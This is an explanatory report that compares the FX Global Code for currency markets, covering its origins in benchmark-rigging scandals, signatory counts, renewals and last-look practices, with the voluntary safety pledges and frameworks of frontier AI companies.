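# Voluntary market conduct codes and what they show about keeping frontier AI safety pledges

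## What are the market codes and the AI safety pledges?

A voluntary conduct code is a written standard of behaviour that firms in an industry promise to follow although no law requires them to. The best-known example in finance is the FX Global Code, a set of 55 principles for the foreign exchange (FX) market. Central banks and trading firms published it in May 2017, after authorities in several countries fined the largest currency dealers billions of dollars for rigging prices. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) have made their own voluntary safety pledges. They have promised to test their models for severe dangers, publish how they manage those dangers and, in the extreme case, hold a model back.

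The currency code is six years older than the first of these AI pledges. In that time, central banks, trading partners and regulators have found several ways to give signing it practical consequences. Some of these might also work on AI companies, while others may depend on features that only a market has.

### How a currency trade works

In a wholesale market, banks, funds, companies and central banks trade large amounts with each other, without retail customers. The currency market is among the biggest, with turnover of more than $5 trillion a day when the Code was launched, according to the Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Global code of conduct sets out good foreign exchange market practice* (2017).

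A Dutch pension fund that holds euros might want $50 million to buy American shares. The fund is part of the buy side, the asset managers, pension funds, hedge funds and companies that use the market. It asks for a price from two or three banks, which are part of the sell side, the firms that quote prices and provide trading. One bank offers $1.10 for each euro, the fund accepts, and the bank becomes its counterparty, the firm on the other side of the trade. The fund now owes about €45.5 million and the bank owes $50 million. If the bank had offered one hundredth of a cent less per euro, the fund would have paid about €4,100 more. Each pensioner's share of that is too small to notice, but over thousands of trades such differences earn a bank a lot of money.

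The bank also learns what its client wants before the rest of the market does. On many electronic systems, it has a "last look", a final chance to accept or reject the client's request at the price the bank has quoted. The bank can use this to protect itself against an outdated price or to trade on what the client has just revealed, and the client will have trouble telling which it did.

### The rigging scandals

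The scandals of 2012 to 2015 concerned benchmarks, the reference rates that people write into contracts. Borrowers and lenders around the world had pegged millions of contracts and loans to one such interest rate, LIBOR (the London Interbank Offered Rate), as Arab News' *Forex scandal* explained. Each day, a panel of large banks estimated their own borrowing costs, and LIBOR was calculated from those estimates. Regulators found that staff at several banks had skewed the estimates to suit their own traders' positions.

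Rigging a currency benchmark took more coordination. Instead of negotiating a price, a fund can ask its bank to trade at a benchmark rate, which reflects market prices around a set time of day. A bank with many such orders to buy euros knows that it will soon sell euros at that rate. If it buys euros beforehand, and then buys heavily while the benchmark is being set, the rate rises and the clients pay the difference. One bank may be too small to move the rate, but several acting together have a better chance.

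A group of traders from rival banks, who nicknamed themselves "The Cartel", compared positions in online chat rooms shortly before the benchmark was set and then traded simultaneously, according to the Justice Department's account in ThinkAdvisor's *Six Banks to Pay $5.8 Billion, 5 Plead Guilty to Market Rigging* (2015). Prosecutors said the collusion took place between December 2007 and January 2013. A US official said in the Los Angeles Times' *5 global banks to pay $5.7 billion in fines over currency manipulation* (2015) that the banks that pleaded guilty over it accounted for at least a quarter of dollar-euro trading.

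In November 2014 five banks agreed to pay almost $3.4 billion to settle claims that they had manipulated currency markets. Fortune's *Banks fined $3.2 billion to settle forex manipulation claims* (2014) reported that records found by British and American regulators showed some of the banks had kept rigging currencies while under investigation over LIBOR. In May 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland agreed to plead guilty over the foreign exchange (FX) market and to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal fines, according to the US Department of Justice's *Five Major Banks Agree to Parent-Level Guilty Pleas*. UBS settled on the same day. Including earlier penalties, the five banks that settled in May paid nearly $9 billion for their conduct in FX, according to Investment Executive's *Banks fined almost US$6B*.

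In December 2012, UBS resolved the LIBOR investigation through a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors don't bring charges as long as the firm keeps to the terms. The Justice Department later concluded that UBS's conduct in currencies had breached the agreement. UBS then agreed to plead guilty over LIBOR and pay $203 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *FX Spot Market Manipulation Press Conference*. The case suggests that a firm may break even a written promise backed by a prosecutor, but that the prosecutor can then impose a penalty.

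### Why the earlier codes failed

Currency dealers had codes of conduct throughout those years. Central banks in the main financial centres sponsor committees where local firms discuss the market, and these committees had endorsed codes of good practice for their own regions. Boge pointed out in *An update on the FX Global Code*, a speech for the Reserve Bank of Australia, that the texts were not identical. The codes mattered more than codes usually do because spot trading, the exchange of one currency for another at today's price, had little regulation of its own. Beyond the general laws against fraud and collusion, a code was often the only written standard.

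The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), the body of central banks and market firms, now maintains the FX Global Code. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the misconduct cases showed that the regional codes had been ineffective because some firms did not know of them or did not adhere to them. In *The Global FX Code of Conduct*, Debelle (2017), the Australian central banker who chaired the drafting of the new code for most of the process, said that firms had on occasion ignored the old codes, "wilfully or otherwise".

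Publicity and training can correct misconduct that comes from ignorance, but deterring wilful misconduct takes a penalty, or at least somebody whose displeasure matters to the firm. In the worst cases, the misconduct seems to have been mostly wilful. The *Fair and Effective Markets Review Final Report* (2015), by the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, concludes that many of the people in recent enforcement cases knew their actions were unacceptable, and that all of them should have known. The officials also blamed standards that lacked detail or enforcement, and a belief among traders that misconduct would go undetected or unpunished.

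They wrote that discipline between trading partners had played "little or no part" in maintaining standards before the financial crisis, and that few of the people they spoke to felt confident this would change. This finding raises doubts about the next code, whose designers wanted much of the pressure on firms to come from other firms in the market.

### Writing the FX Global Code

The British officials recommended a single global code for FX in June 2015, but central banks had already begun work on one. In May, the governors who meet at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, had commissioned a working group to write the code and devise ways of getting firms to adhere to it.

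Debelle led the central bankers for most of the two years. David Puth, chief executive of the currency settlement company CLS, led a second group from the private sector, with members from banks, asset managers, companies and trading platforms. Together the two groups represented the 16 largest FX centres. Drafts went out through the regional committees and trade associations and drew more than 10,000 comments, although by Debelle's account only a few issues caused serious disagreement. The consultation at least made more firms aware of the code, since a firm that has argued over a draft knows that the code exists.

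A first part came out in May 2016 and the whole Code on 25 May 2017. That day, the central bank governors confirmed that they would follow the Code in their own dealings and would expect the same of their regular FX counterparties, except where this would interfere with their policy functions. The BIS's *Central bank Governors welcome global code of conduct for currency markets* (2017) also records that they expected adherence from members of the committees they sponsor. Those committees had produced the regional codes. For the first time, central banks around the world together attached the same expectation to a single text.

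The GFXC has revised that text twice, in July 2021 and December 2024. In the current version, the Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *FX Global Code*, the 55 principles fall under six headings:

| Heading | Principles | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 1–3 | Honesty, professional standards, conflicts of interest |
| Governance | 4–7 | Who in the firm is responsible for its FX business, and how the firm oversees it |
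| Execution | 8–18 | How firms handle orders and carry out trades, including last look |
| Information sharing | 19–23 | Protecting confidential information, communicating clearly |
| Risk management and compliance | 24–41 | Controls against credit, legal, technology and other risks |
| Confirmation and settlement | 42–55 | Agreeing the details of a trade and exchanging the money |

The chat rooms would fall under information sharing, which only five principles cover. More than half of the Code deals with controls and back-office procedures that few outsiders would connect with a scandal.

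The drafters chose principles over detailed rules. Debelle argued that the more prescriptive a code is, the easier it is to get around, and that a broad principle forces traders to think about what they are doing. Under Principle 3, for example, a firm should eliminate conflicts of interest or manage them effectively, and if it can do neither, it should disclose enough for the client to decide whether to go ahead. The drawback is that an outsider will find it hard to prove a breach. An auditor would struggle to show, for instance, that a bank had breached Principle 1, under which firms should "strive for the highest ethical standards".

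The Code itself creates no legal duty. Firms must still obey the law wherever they do business, and following the Code is no defence if they break the law. The GFXC is not a regulator and has no power to investigate anyone. Some countries have since built the Code into their own regulatory frameworks, and their regulators may expect or even require firms to follow its principles.

### What a firm signs

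A firm declares itself by issuing a Statement of Commitment, a standard text one paragraph long with blanks for the firm's name and the date. Signing it amounts to three claims:

1. The firm backs the Code and accepts that its principles describe good practice in currency trading.
2. The firm is committed to conducting its FX business in a manner consistent with those principles.
3. The firm considers that it has taken appropriate steps to align its business with them, given the size and complexity of that business and the way the firm takes part in the market.

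The third claim has the most substance. The other two express an opinion and an intention, but this one describes work the firm has already done, so it can be false on the day of signing. It is also the most flexible, because each firm decides for itself which steps are appropriate. Firms have this latitude because the same wording has to suit both a global bank with hundreds of dealers and a manufacturer that buys currency once a month.

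The GFXC suggests that a firm prepare by comparing its own policies with the principles and filling the gaps, and its explanatory note allows most firms 6 to 12 months for this. Afterwards the firm has no duty to report to the GFXC or undergo an audit. It can publish its Statement on an online public register or show it privately to its trading partners.

### The AI companies' promises

The AI pledges began in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

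The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it could do, such as helping someone build a weapon or copying itself. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their new models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to research social harms such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. They would presumably have done this last work anyway.

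Outsiders can check some of these commitments, such as whether a report on a new model exists. It is much harder to hold a company to a promise to "invest in" or "prioritize" something. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of the commitments call for outside oversight but don't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

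The second round was more international and more demanding. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The 16 signatories included all seven original White House companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the others as Cohere, IBM, xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai. Later additions brought the number to 20.

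These companies affirmed practices that match the eight White House commitments almost item for item, and each also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, reproduced in the document archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what a framework should contain. The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explains how it will keep the risk below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

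The FX Global Code requires no sacrifice on that scale. A bank that follows the Code fully still has a currency business, whereas an AI company that followed this clause might have to write off its most valuable product. The AI commitments do leave companies some discretion, though. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their adherence. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

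A frontier safety framework is the document in which a company states the Seoul promise in its own words. A few companies had one before Seoul, including OpenAI, which adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These separate documents are where the AI pledges least resemble the currency market's code. A bank signs a text that its customers, competitors and central bank agreed on together. The Seoul signatories agreed on an outline, and each company writes its own thresholds and can change them later, so two companies can both keep the promise with quite different thresholds. The European Union's code of practice offers a common text, but it rests on a statute.

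### When a pledge sticks

The number of signatures is a poor measure of whether firms will keep any of these promises. The industry's own committees formally backed the regional FX codes, but traders still rigged the benchmarks. A pledge is effective if firms sign it, renew it when its terms change, act on it, and keep it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

Signing is the easiest of the four to observe. A Statement of Commitment carries a firm's name and a date, and the Seoul signatories appear on a government list. A signature establishes which firm others can hold to which commitments. The old regional codes could not do this for firms that had never heard of them.

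Renewal matters because a firm that signed in 2018 committed itself to a text that the GFXC has since revised twice. The GFXC asks signatories only to consider renewing. The Bank of England (2025) renewed its Statement in June 2025, six months after the latest revision. AI companies present nearly the opposite problem because they amend their own promises. A new version of a framework therefore proves little until somebody has compared it with the old one to see what was removed.

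The GFXC uses "adherence" to mean acting on a pledge. Outsiders cannot see most of this, including what a pension fund's bank does during the last look or how an AI company runs its safety tests. The evidence has to come from the firm's own disclosures, from data that happen to reveal its behaviour, or from an inspector with access.

A firm can pass these three tests in quiet times without giving anything up. The fourth applies only when the promise conflicts with the firm's interest. A currency dealer might have to give up the profit from trading on a client's request before deciding whether to accept it. An AI company might have to delay a model for months while competitors release theirs or, under the Seoul commitments, never release it at all. Clear cases are scarce, partly because a firm that holds back rarely announces what it would otherwise have earned.

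## How many firms signed the FX Global Code, and who held back?

By June 2026 the public registers held 1,549 Statements of Commitment to the FX Global Code, according to the minutes of the GFXC's *Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2026). The figure comes from the Global Index, a GFXC web page for searching the registers. Banks signed early and in large numbers. Many of their buy-side clients have never signed, although they had the most to gain from better conduct by dealers, and central bankers have spent years trying to persuade them.

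### What the count includes

In April 2018, eleven months after the launch, the GFXC (2018) knew of 123 Statements on eight registers. It called its figures a minimum because it counted only Statements it could verify. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The FX Global Code*, almost 1,100 entities had signed by July 2021, which works out to about 25 more each month since April 2018.

Growth has been much slower since July 2021, averaging about five more firms a month. The index stood at 1,290 in November 2023 (GFXC, *Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting*, 2023 minutes), 1,328 in December 2024 (GFXC, 2025) and 1,388 in December 2025 (GFXC, *Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting*, December 2025 minutes). Some slowdown was inevitable, because the firms with the strongest reasons to sign had already done so.

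The index then gained 161 Statements in six months, more than in the previous two years combined. Most of this increase was administrative, because the GFXC had added Indonesia's register to those the index searches, which brought in 120 Statements at once. The GFXC reported only 18 new entries for 2026. The other 23 are unexplained, although some firms may have signed in the last weeks of 2025, after the December count. Without the Indonesian register, the total would have risen by about 3%. Gerardo García of the Bank of Mexico, who chaired the June meeting, acknowledged that the number of adhering institutions was rising more slowly than before.

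The figures for 2025 are also slightly inconsistent. In its July minutes, *Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2025), the GFXC reported 44 new Statements for the first half of the year. In December it gave the same figure for the whole year, although the total had grown by 19 since July and by 60 since the previous December. These discrepancies are small compared with the total of 1,388 but large compared with a year's growth, so the index is a poor guide to whether a particular recruitment effort worked.

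The GFXC warns that its total may count some firms twice because they appear on more than one register. The total also leaves out firms that show their Statement to trading partners privately or use it only inside the firm. When the GFXC (2024) surveyed the market in autumn 2023, 262 firms answered a question about how they used the Statement. Of these, 56% had posted one on a public register and 17% used it only internally.

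A bigger problem is that the GFXC's minutes give the total without the number of firms that could have signed. That number is hard to pin down because the Code is meant for every firm that trades in the wholesale currency market. As a very rough guide, Nordstrom (2023), the head of the New York Fed's markets functions, said in her speech *The FX Global Code* that the settlement company CLS has more than 35,000 indirect participants. Many of these are probably funds that share a manager, and one manager's signature might cover them all. Dividing 1,549 by 35,000 would therefore understate adoption, perhaps by a lot.

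The minutes don't give the signatories' share of trading either, but it is probably far higher than their share of firms. The BIS told the GFXC's December 2025 meeting that currency turnover had averaged $9.6 trillion a day that April, and a dealer is on at least one side of most of those trades. If the largest dealers have all signed, most trading by value involves a signatory, even when the client hasn't signed. The index doesn't show this because it counts a global bank and a small exporter as one signatory each.

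The companies that held back are easier to identify for the Seoul commitments than for the FX Global Code. So few companies build frontier AI that anyone who follows the industry can list the ones that haven't signed.

### Dealers first, clients later

According to Nordstrom, the earliest signatories were bank dealers, trading platforms and technology providers. Banks still accounted for 64% of all Statements in December 2025. About six years after the launch, *Six Years On*, an opinion piece in Global Trading, counted 84 asset managers, 30 companies and 15 pension funds among the more than 1,150 signatories on the GFXC's register. These buy-side signatories made up about 11% of the total.

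Central banks had noticed the imbalance early. The BIS governors asked their Markets Committee, a group of senior central bank officials, to assess how well the Code was working. The committee's chair, Jacqueline Loh of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, reported the findings in a letter to Debelle, then chair of the GFXC (BIS, *Assessment of the effectiveness of the FX Global Code*, 2020). Loh was encouraged by the growing number of Statements and by market feedback about behaviour, but wrote that "only a fraction" of the largest buy-side firms, such as asset managers, had adopted the Code. She gave no figure, but explained that the gap mattered because these firms' share of currency trading was growing.

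Debelle publicly agreed, saying in *Buy side still not adopting global forex code* that many buy-side firms had still not embraced the Code and that the GFXC had to address some of the issues they had raised about it. Vanguard, the world's second-largest asset manager, signed while the GFXC was preparing its first revision of the Code. FX Markets' *Guy Debelle on the FX Global Code* described this as a big publicity win but named other large managers that hadn't signed, including Aberdeen Standard Investments.

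Nordstrom reported that by October 2023, 11 of the 15 largest American asset managers adhered to the Code. Together they managed about $36 trillion. The count is better evidence than the index because it shows what share of a known group adhered, and because it covers the firms the Markets Committee was worried about. But it covers only one country, and there is no matching figure for 2020, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came after Loh's letter.

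### The 2023 survey

The GFXC's survey, run between 20 September and 18 October 2023, gives the fullest picture of adoption. It drew 333 responses, about 53% from the sell side, 43% from the buy side and the rest from other firms. Of all respondents, 68% said they had fully adopted the Code, up from 59% in 2019. Full adoption was much more common on the sell side, where 80% reported it, than on the buy side, where 51% did. Another 16% of buy-side respondents were unfamiliar or very unfamiliar with the Code, which was then six years old.

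These percentages are probably too high for the market as a whole. Firms chose whether to answer, and a firm that has spent months adopting a code is more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it than one that has ignored it. The respondents were also an odd mix, since almost half were banks and only four were hedge funds. More of them had their main trading desk in Mexico (43) than in the United Kingdom (31) or the United States (23), although London and New York are far larger currency markets. The gap between the two sides is more believable than either figure, because the same bias should have affected both, though not necessarily equally.

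"Fully adopted" was also self-reported. The survey has 226 firms in this category, but only 148 respondents had a Statement on a public register. Some of the rest will have used the Statement privately.

The 226 firms took a little over ten months on average to adopt the Code, within the 6 to 12 months that the GFXC suggests. Among the firms that had adopted the Code or were on their way to doing so, 84% had trained staff or planned to, 81% were writing the Code into their internal policies, and 61% compared their existing practices with the principles to find gaps. Only 27% linked staff performance reviews to the Code, the step a trader would be most likely to notice. When asked what made continued adherence difficult, 36% of these firms mentioned adjusting internal procedures and 27% mentioned keeping records to prove that they followed the Code.

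The survey is much less useful on why firms refused. Only two respondents answered that question, the same number that said they had no intention of adopting the Code. Both thought the benefits were too limited to justify the costs, and both said they might change their minds if they had clear reasons why adherence would benefit their firm. Another 37 firms hadn't decided, and their reasons would have been more interesting.

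### Why the buy side held back

Lisa Dukes, a member of the GFXC's working group on motives for adherence, presented 79 survey responses at the December meeting recorded in *Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2022). The time needed was a key factor for buy-side firms where currency trading is a minor part of the business. Many respondents also wanted to understand better what they would gain.

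A large bank with a currency dealing room can spread the cost of ten months of legal and compliance work over a huge number of trades. A pension fund has far fewer trades to spread it over, and its compliance staff have many other rules to deal with.

The Code's contents add to the work a fund must do before signing. Much of the text describes what dealers do, and a fund that only requests prices doesn't set mark-ups or use last look. It still has to decide whether each principle applies to it, and ideally record why. Saher Kazmi, chief compliance officer of the Canadian manager CIBC Asset Management, told the June 2026 meeting that her firm had at first found some of the execution principles hard to validate.

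In December 2025 Dukes, by then chair of the working group, reported that the wording of the Statement itself was a barrier for some buy-side firms. The minutes don't record which words. The most likely problem is the claim that the firm has already taken appropriate steps to align its business with the Code, which a cautious lawyer may not want the firm to make publicly. This is unlikely to be the main obstacle, however. In the 2023 survey, only 2 of the 262 firms that answered the question avoided the Statement because of legal or compliance risk, while 9 avoided it because they saw no clear benefit. Most of those 262 had already adopted the Code, though, so firms whose lawyers had put them off altogether may be missing.

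The lack of visible benefit seems to me the strongest of these explanations, if one compares what each side gets for signing.

A dealer has pressing reasons to sign the Code. Central banks expect adherence from the firms they regularly trade with, and by December 2022 three trading platforms required it of firms that quoted prices on their anonymous venues. A pension fund that never trades with a central bank and never quotes a price faces neither demand. Even among firms that expected a Statement from their counterparties, only about a fifth said they would reduce or stop trading with a counterparty that lacked one.

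The fund also gets most of the Code's protection without signing. If its bank stops misusing last look, the fund gets better prices either way. Economists call this free riding, and it would explain why clients were slower to sign than dealers, even though the Code was largely a response to what dealers had done to clients.

Some buy-side firms do see benefits. At the June meeting recorded in the GFXC's *Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2022), Dagmara Fijalkowski of the Canadian bank RBC explained how a global asset manager uses the Code to train staff, who then feel able to demand better execution from banks. That is a good reason to read the Code, but a fund could make the same demands without signing it. Following the Code can also take little extra work. Emrah Mahmutoglu of Royal Philips, the Dutch health technology company, said in June 2026 that many of its existing procedures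 already matched the principles.

### What the GFXC tried

Loh's 2020 letter had proposed two remedies. The GFXC could clarify how much of the Code applied to a firm with simple needs, and get public authorities and other firms to explain to the most senior people at buy-side firms why they should sign.

The GFXC acted on the first suggestion by creating an online questionnaire, the Proportionality Self-Assessment Tool. A firm answers questions about its currency business and receives a report that highlights the principles most relevant to it. A working group started developing the tool in December 2021 and showed a prototype in June 2022. Most of the firms that tried the pilot version found it useful, but they asked for simpler terms, examples and a glossary. The tool went live in June 2023.

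Kazmi said the tool had made attesting to the Code less work, and the GFXC reported in July 2025 that its use had increased over the past year. In November 2023, the committee wanted to know whether the tool had produced many signatures, and asked its local committees for feedback. The index had grown by about 95 Statements, or 8%, in the year to that meeting, and it grew by only 38 over the following year. The tool may well have helped firms that were already interested, and growth might have been even slower without it, but it did not reverse the slowdown.

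Progress on the second suggestion took longer. The European Central Bank reported in December 2022 that approaching buy-side firms at a senior level had been particularly successful, but the working group did not suggest a letter inviting companies to adopt the Code, aimed at their top management, until July 2025. Some jurisdictions had sent it by June 2026. A separate letter to large investors that had not signed, the group Loh had singled out more than six years earlier, was still being prepared. The minutes report no signatures from either letter, and Alan Stewart of Goldman Sachs, a member of the working group, stressed that they needed a consistent way to follow up.

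The working group has also sought recognition for the Code outside the currency market. It asked rating agencies to consider adherence when they score companies on environmental, social and governance standards, and it raised a similar idea with auditors. Both conversations were still exploratory in November 2023. The group has made more progress in education. The CFA Institute, which runs a widely held qualification for investment professionals, agreed to teach the Code, and a webinar series with the institute drew more than 4,500 registrations. Those who registered may one day influence their employers, but attending a webinar does not commit a firm to the Code.

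In December 2025 the committee also supported a review of the Statement's wording. New wording could remove an obstacle to signing with little effort. More firms might sign if the GFXC weakened the claim that a firm has already aligned its business with the Code, but a trading partner would learn less from each signature.

### Who renewed?

A signature can also become outdated when the Code is revised. The July 2021 revision changed 11 of the 55 principles, and the GFXC allowed the firms most affected up to 12 months to adapt. In June 2022, near the end of that period, it said it expected firms that had not yet renewed their Statements to do so "shortly". That December it reported more than 80 new signatories since the revision and "many others" that had refreshed an earlier Statement. The Code has more than a thousand signatories, so "many others" could mean a few hundred firms or nearly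 all of them.

Renewal appears to have been far from complete. The register in the European Association of Corporate Treasurers' *FX Global Code* listed a spring 2019 Statement from Puma, the sportswear company, alongside entries from 2024. Puma may have followed every later change without updating its entry, but a total built from registers like this one would count it the same way as a firm that signed in 2019 and forgot about the Code. In the GFXC's 2023 survey, 15% to 18% of respondents were unaware of the 2021 changes, depending on whether the question was about anonymous trading, algorithmic trading or settlement risk. Some of them may never have signed.

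The December 2024 revision was lighter, changing five principles, and the GFXC again gave firms 12 months to renew. Seven months later, García asked local committees to keep reminding firms to do so. The Reserve Bank of India renewed in September 2025, and the South African Reserve Bank reported in June 2026 that it had signed the new version. Both central banks have seats on the committee that wrote the revision, so their renewals are weak evidence of how ordinary signatories responded.

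Some firms reassess their practices when they renew their Statements. QIC, an Australian investment manager, reassesses its whole currency business against the Code every three years, in step with the reviews, and again if its business model changes. The GFXC asks only that firms take appropriate steps to keep their Statements accurate, so a firm could do much less than QIC and still meet that requirement.

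Newer adoption figures should come from a survey that the GFXC launched on 5 August 2026, covering awareness, adoption and the effect of the 2024 revision. It extended the deadline to 18 September, and its home page still showed no results in mid-November.

After the 2021 revision, Hong Kong's banking regulator told the institutions it authorises that it expected them to review the new text, change their practices where necessary and renew their Statements, according to Linklaters' *HKMA expects AIs to renew Statement of Commitment to FX Global Code* (the "AIs" are authorised institutions). This is closer to compulsion than a reminder is, because a bank will find it harder to ignore the regulator that licenses it than a committee with no powers. But such pressure falls mainly on banks, which were already the most likely to sign. The Full FX's *UK Regulator Renews Recognition of FX Global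 Code* suggested that many more asset managers could sign, and that the prospect of the British regulator looking more closely at those that don't might persuade them.

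## Did trading behaviour improve after the FX Global Code?

On one large platform that has published figures, dealers now answer clients' trade requests much faster than they did before the FX Global Code. It is much harder to tell whether the Code caused this. The best test is last look, the practice of letting a dealer reject a trade after the client has accepted its price, because platforms can time it to the millisecond and a dealer that uses it fairly gives up some profit.

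### How a dealer can use the delay

The GFXC's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) describes how last look works. A dealer streams prices to many clients at once, and a client asks to trade at one of them. The dealer runs a validity check to confirm that the details of the request make sense and that the client has enough credit. It also runs a price check, comparing the price it quoted with its own estimate of the current price. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, the dealer can reject the request. The client then learns whether it has a trade.

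Dealers have legitimate reasons to want these checks. A dealer might show the same €10 million to twenty clients on several platforms and not want to sell it twenty times. Some fast traders also look for dealers that are slow to update their prices, and trade with them before they catch up. *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look* (2018), a modelling paper, treats last look as a defence against this practice, known as latency arbitrage.

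A dealer who waits longer than the checks need can profit at the client's expense. Suppose a client asks to buy €10 million at $1.1000 per euro, and the dealer waits 100 milliseconds before deciding. If the euro rises to $1.1002, the dealer rejects the request and the client has to pay $2,000 more elsewhere. If the euro falls to $1.0998, the dealer accepts and can buy the euros for $2,000 less than the client is paying. The client has in effect given the dealer a free option. A longer wait makes the option more valuable because the price can move further.

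This example assumes an asymmetric price check, in which the dealer rejects trades only when the price has moved against it. Under a symmetric check, the dealer also rejects trades when the price has moved too far in its favour, so it gains much less from waiting. Some dealers instead accept the trade and pass the better price on to the client.

A dealer can do more harm by trading on the request before answering it, because the client then bears the risk of the dealer's trade. Knowing that a client wants €10 million, the dealer buys euros for itself at $1.1000. If the price then rises to $1.1002, perhaps partly because of its own buying, it rejects the request and sells the euros at a profit. If the price falls, it accepts the request and passes the euros to the client without taking a loss.

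Clients struggle to catch this because they see only a rejection and a price that has moved. On anonymous platforms, they don't know which dealer rejected them. In submissions published by the GFXC (2017), one anonymous contributor estimated that an asset manager would have to spend several million dollars a year on data and expertise to detect such trading. The contributor thought the practice probably cost a typical manager less than a million, so tolerating it made financial sense.

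### How the GFXC tightened its guidance

The May 2017 version of Principle 17 said dealers should disclose how they used last look and use it only to check validity and price. It was less firm about trading during the last look window, saying that using information from the client's request was "likely inconsistent with good market practice". The drafting groups had disagreed about this, and on the day the Code came out the GFXC asked the wider market for its views.

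The GFXC received 33 responses, about half of them from banks. Around a third of respondents thought that trading in the window could sometimes help the client (GFXC, 2017). For example, a small bank that can't take on currency risk might accept a trade only if it could first buy the currency from a larger bank. The other two thirds thought the practice was inconsistent with good conduct, and many said they knew of no evidence that clients benefited. Most respondents favoured stronger wording, and most of those who did were banks.

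In December 2017 the GFXC replaced "likely inconsistent" with a direct statement that dealers should not use a client's request in their hedging or pricing while deciding whether to accept it. If a client asks to buy €25 million, for example, the dealer should not respond by raising its euro prices on other platforms, though it can keep updating them for other reasons. The small banks got an exception, called "cover and deal", which applies only if the client understands that the bank will trade in the market first, the bank passes on everything it buys or sells, and the bank has documented and disclosed the arrangement.

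Several respondents had asked the GFXC for guidance on how long a dealer could hold a request, and others wanted symmetric checks or an end to last look, but the committee put all of these outside the scope of the exercise. A dealer could therefore hold a request for 200 milliseconds, apply an asymmetric check, and still reasonably argue that it was following Principle 17, provided it disclosed both practices.

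Some dealers later came under pressure over additional hold time, the delay they add to the checks. While Debelle still chaired the GFXC, his remarks on the practice at a London event led them to review their policies in a hurry. Risk.net reported in *Last look* that some wouldn't say what they had decided. The committee then confirmed that dealers should add no delay, which some market participants called a "game changer" in *GFXC confirms zero hold times in last look*.

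The GFXC said in August 2021 guidance that any delay beyond what the two checks require goes against Principle 17. It said dealers should disclose the minimum and maximum length of their window and whether their price check is symmetric, and should be able to give at least a broad reason for each rejection. It also listed warning signs for clients, such as a dealer taking noticeably longer to reject trades than to accept them.

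This guidance has a weaker status than the December 2017 revision because it is a separate paper, not part of the Code. A firm's Statement of Commitment refers to the Code's principles, so a dealer could argue that it never agreed to the paper's interpretation of them. *Patience the Path for GFXC Over Pre-Hedging* (Lambert, 2024) reported that in 2024 the GFXC was still only discussing whether to add a link to the paper.

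The UK's Financial Conduct Authority made the argument harder to sustain, because a London dealer can dismiss a committee's guidance paper more easily than the views of its own regulator. In 2021 the regulator warned that additional hold time was inconsistent with the Code and that a firm should not prolong the window to see whether prices move in its favour, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator warns firms about certain last look practices*.

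### The NEX study

The best-known evidence that conduct improved comes from NEX Markets, which in 2018 owned EBS Direct, a platform where clients trade directly with dealers. In the 18 months to September 2018, average hold times among the platform's ten largest dealers fell from 93 milliseconds to 37, and reject rates fell from 5.3% of requests to 3.15%, according to Markets Media's *Global FX Code Brings Improved Behaviour*. NEX also reported that spreads, the gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices, had narrowed. Its chief executive, Seth Johnson, credited the Code with "a sea change in behaviour for the better".

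The starting point is sensible because it falls about two months before the Code's launch. These are also records of what dealers did, which makes them better evidence than opinions. The change benefited clients, whatever caused it.

NEX's explanation for the shorter hold times is weaker than its measurements. According to The TRADE's *Global FX Code making an impact as 'last look' executions diminish*, NEX attributed them to Principle 17 and argued that the December 2017 amendment had made dealers more transparent, so that clients could compare their reject rates. But the amendment mainly banned trading during the last look window, and the GFXC had deliberately avoided saying how long the window should be. Disclosure may still have helped, because a dealer that has to publish a long waiting time may prefer to shorten it. NEX also took the shorter times as a sign that fewer firms were using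 last look, but that doesn't follow, because dealers can shorten their waiting times and still use it.

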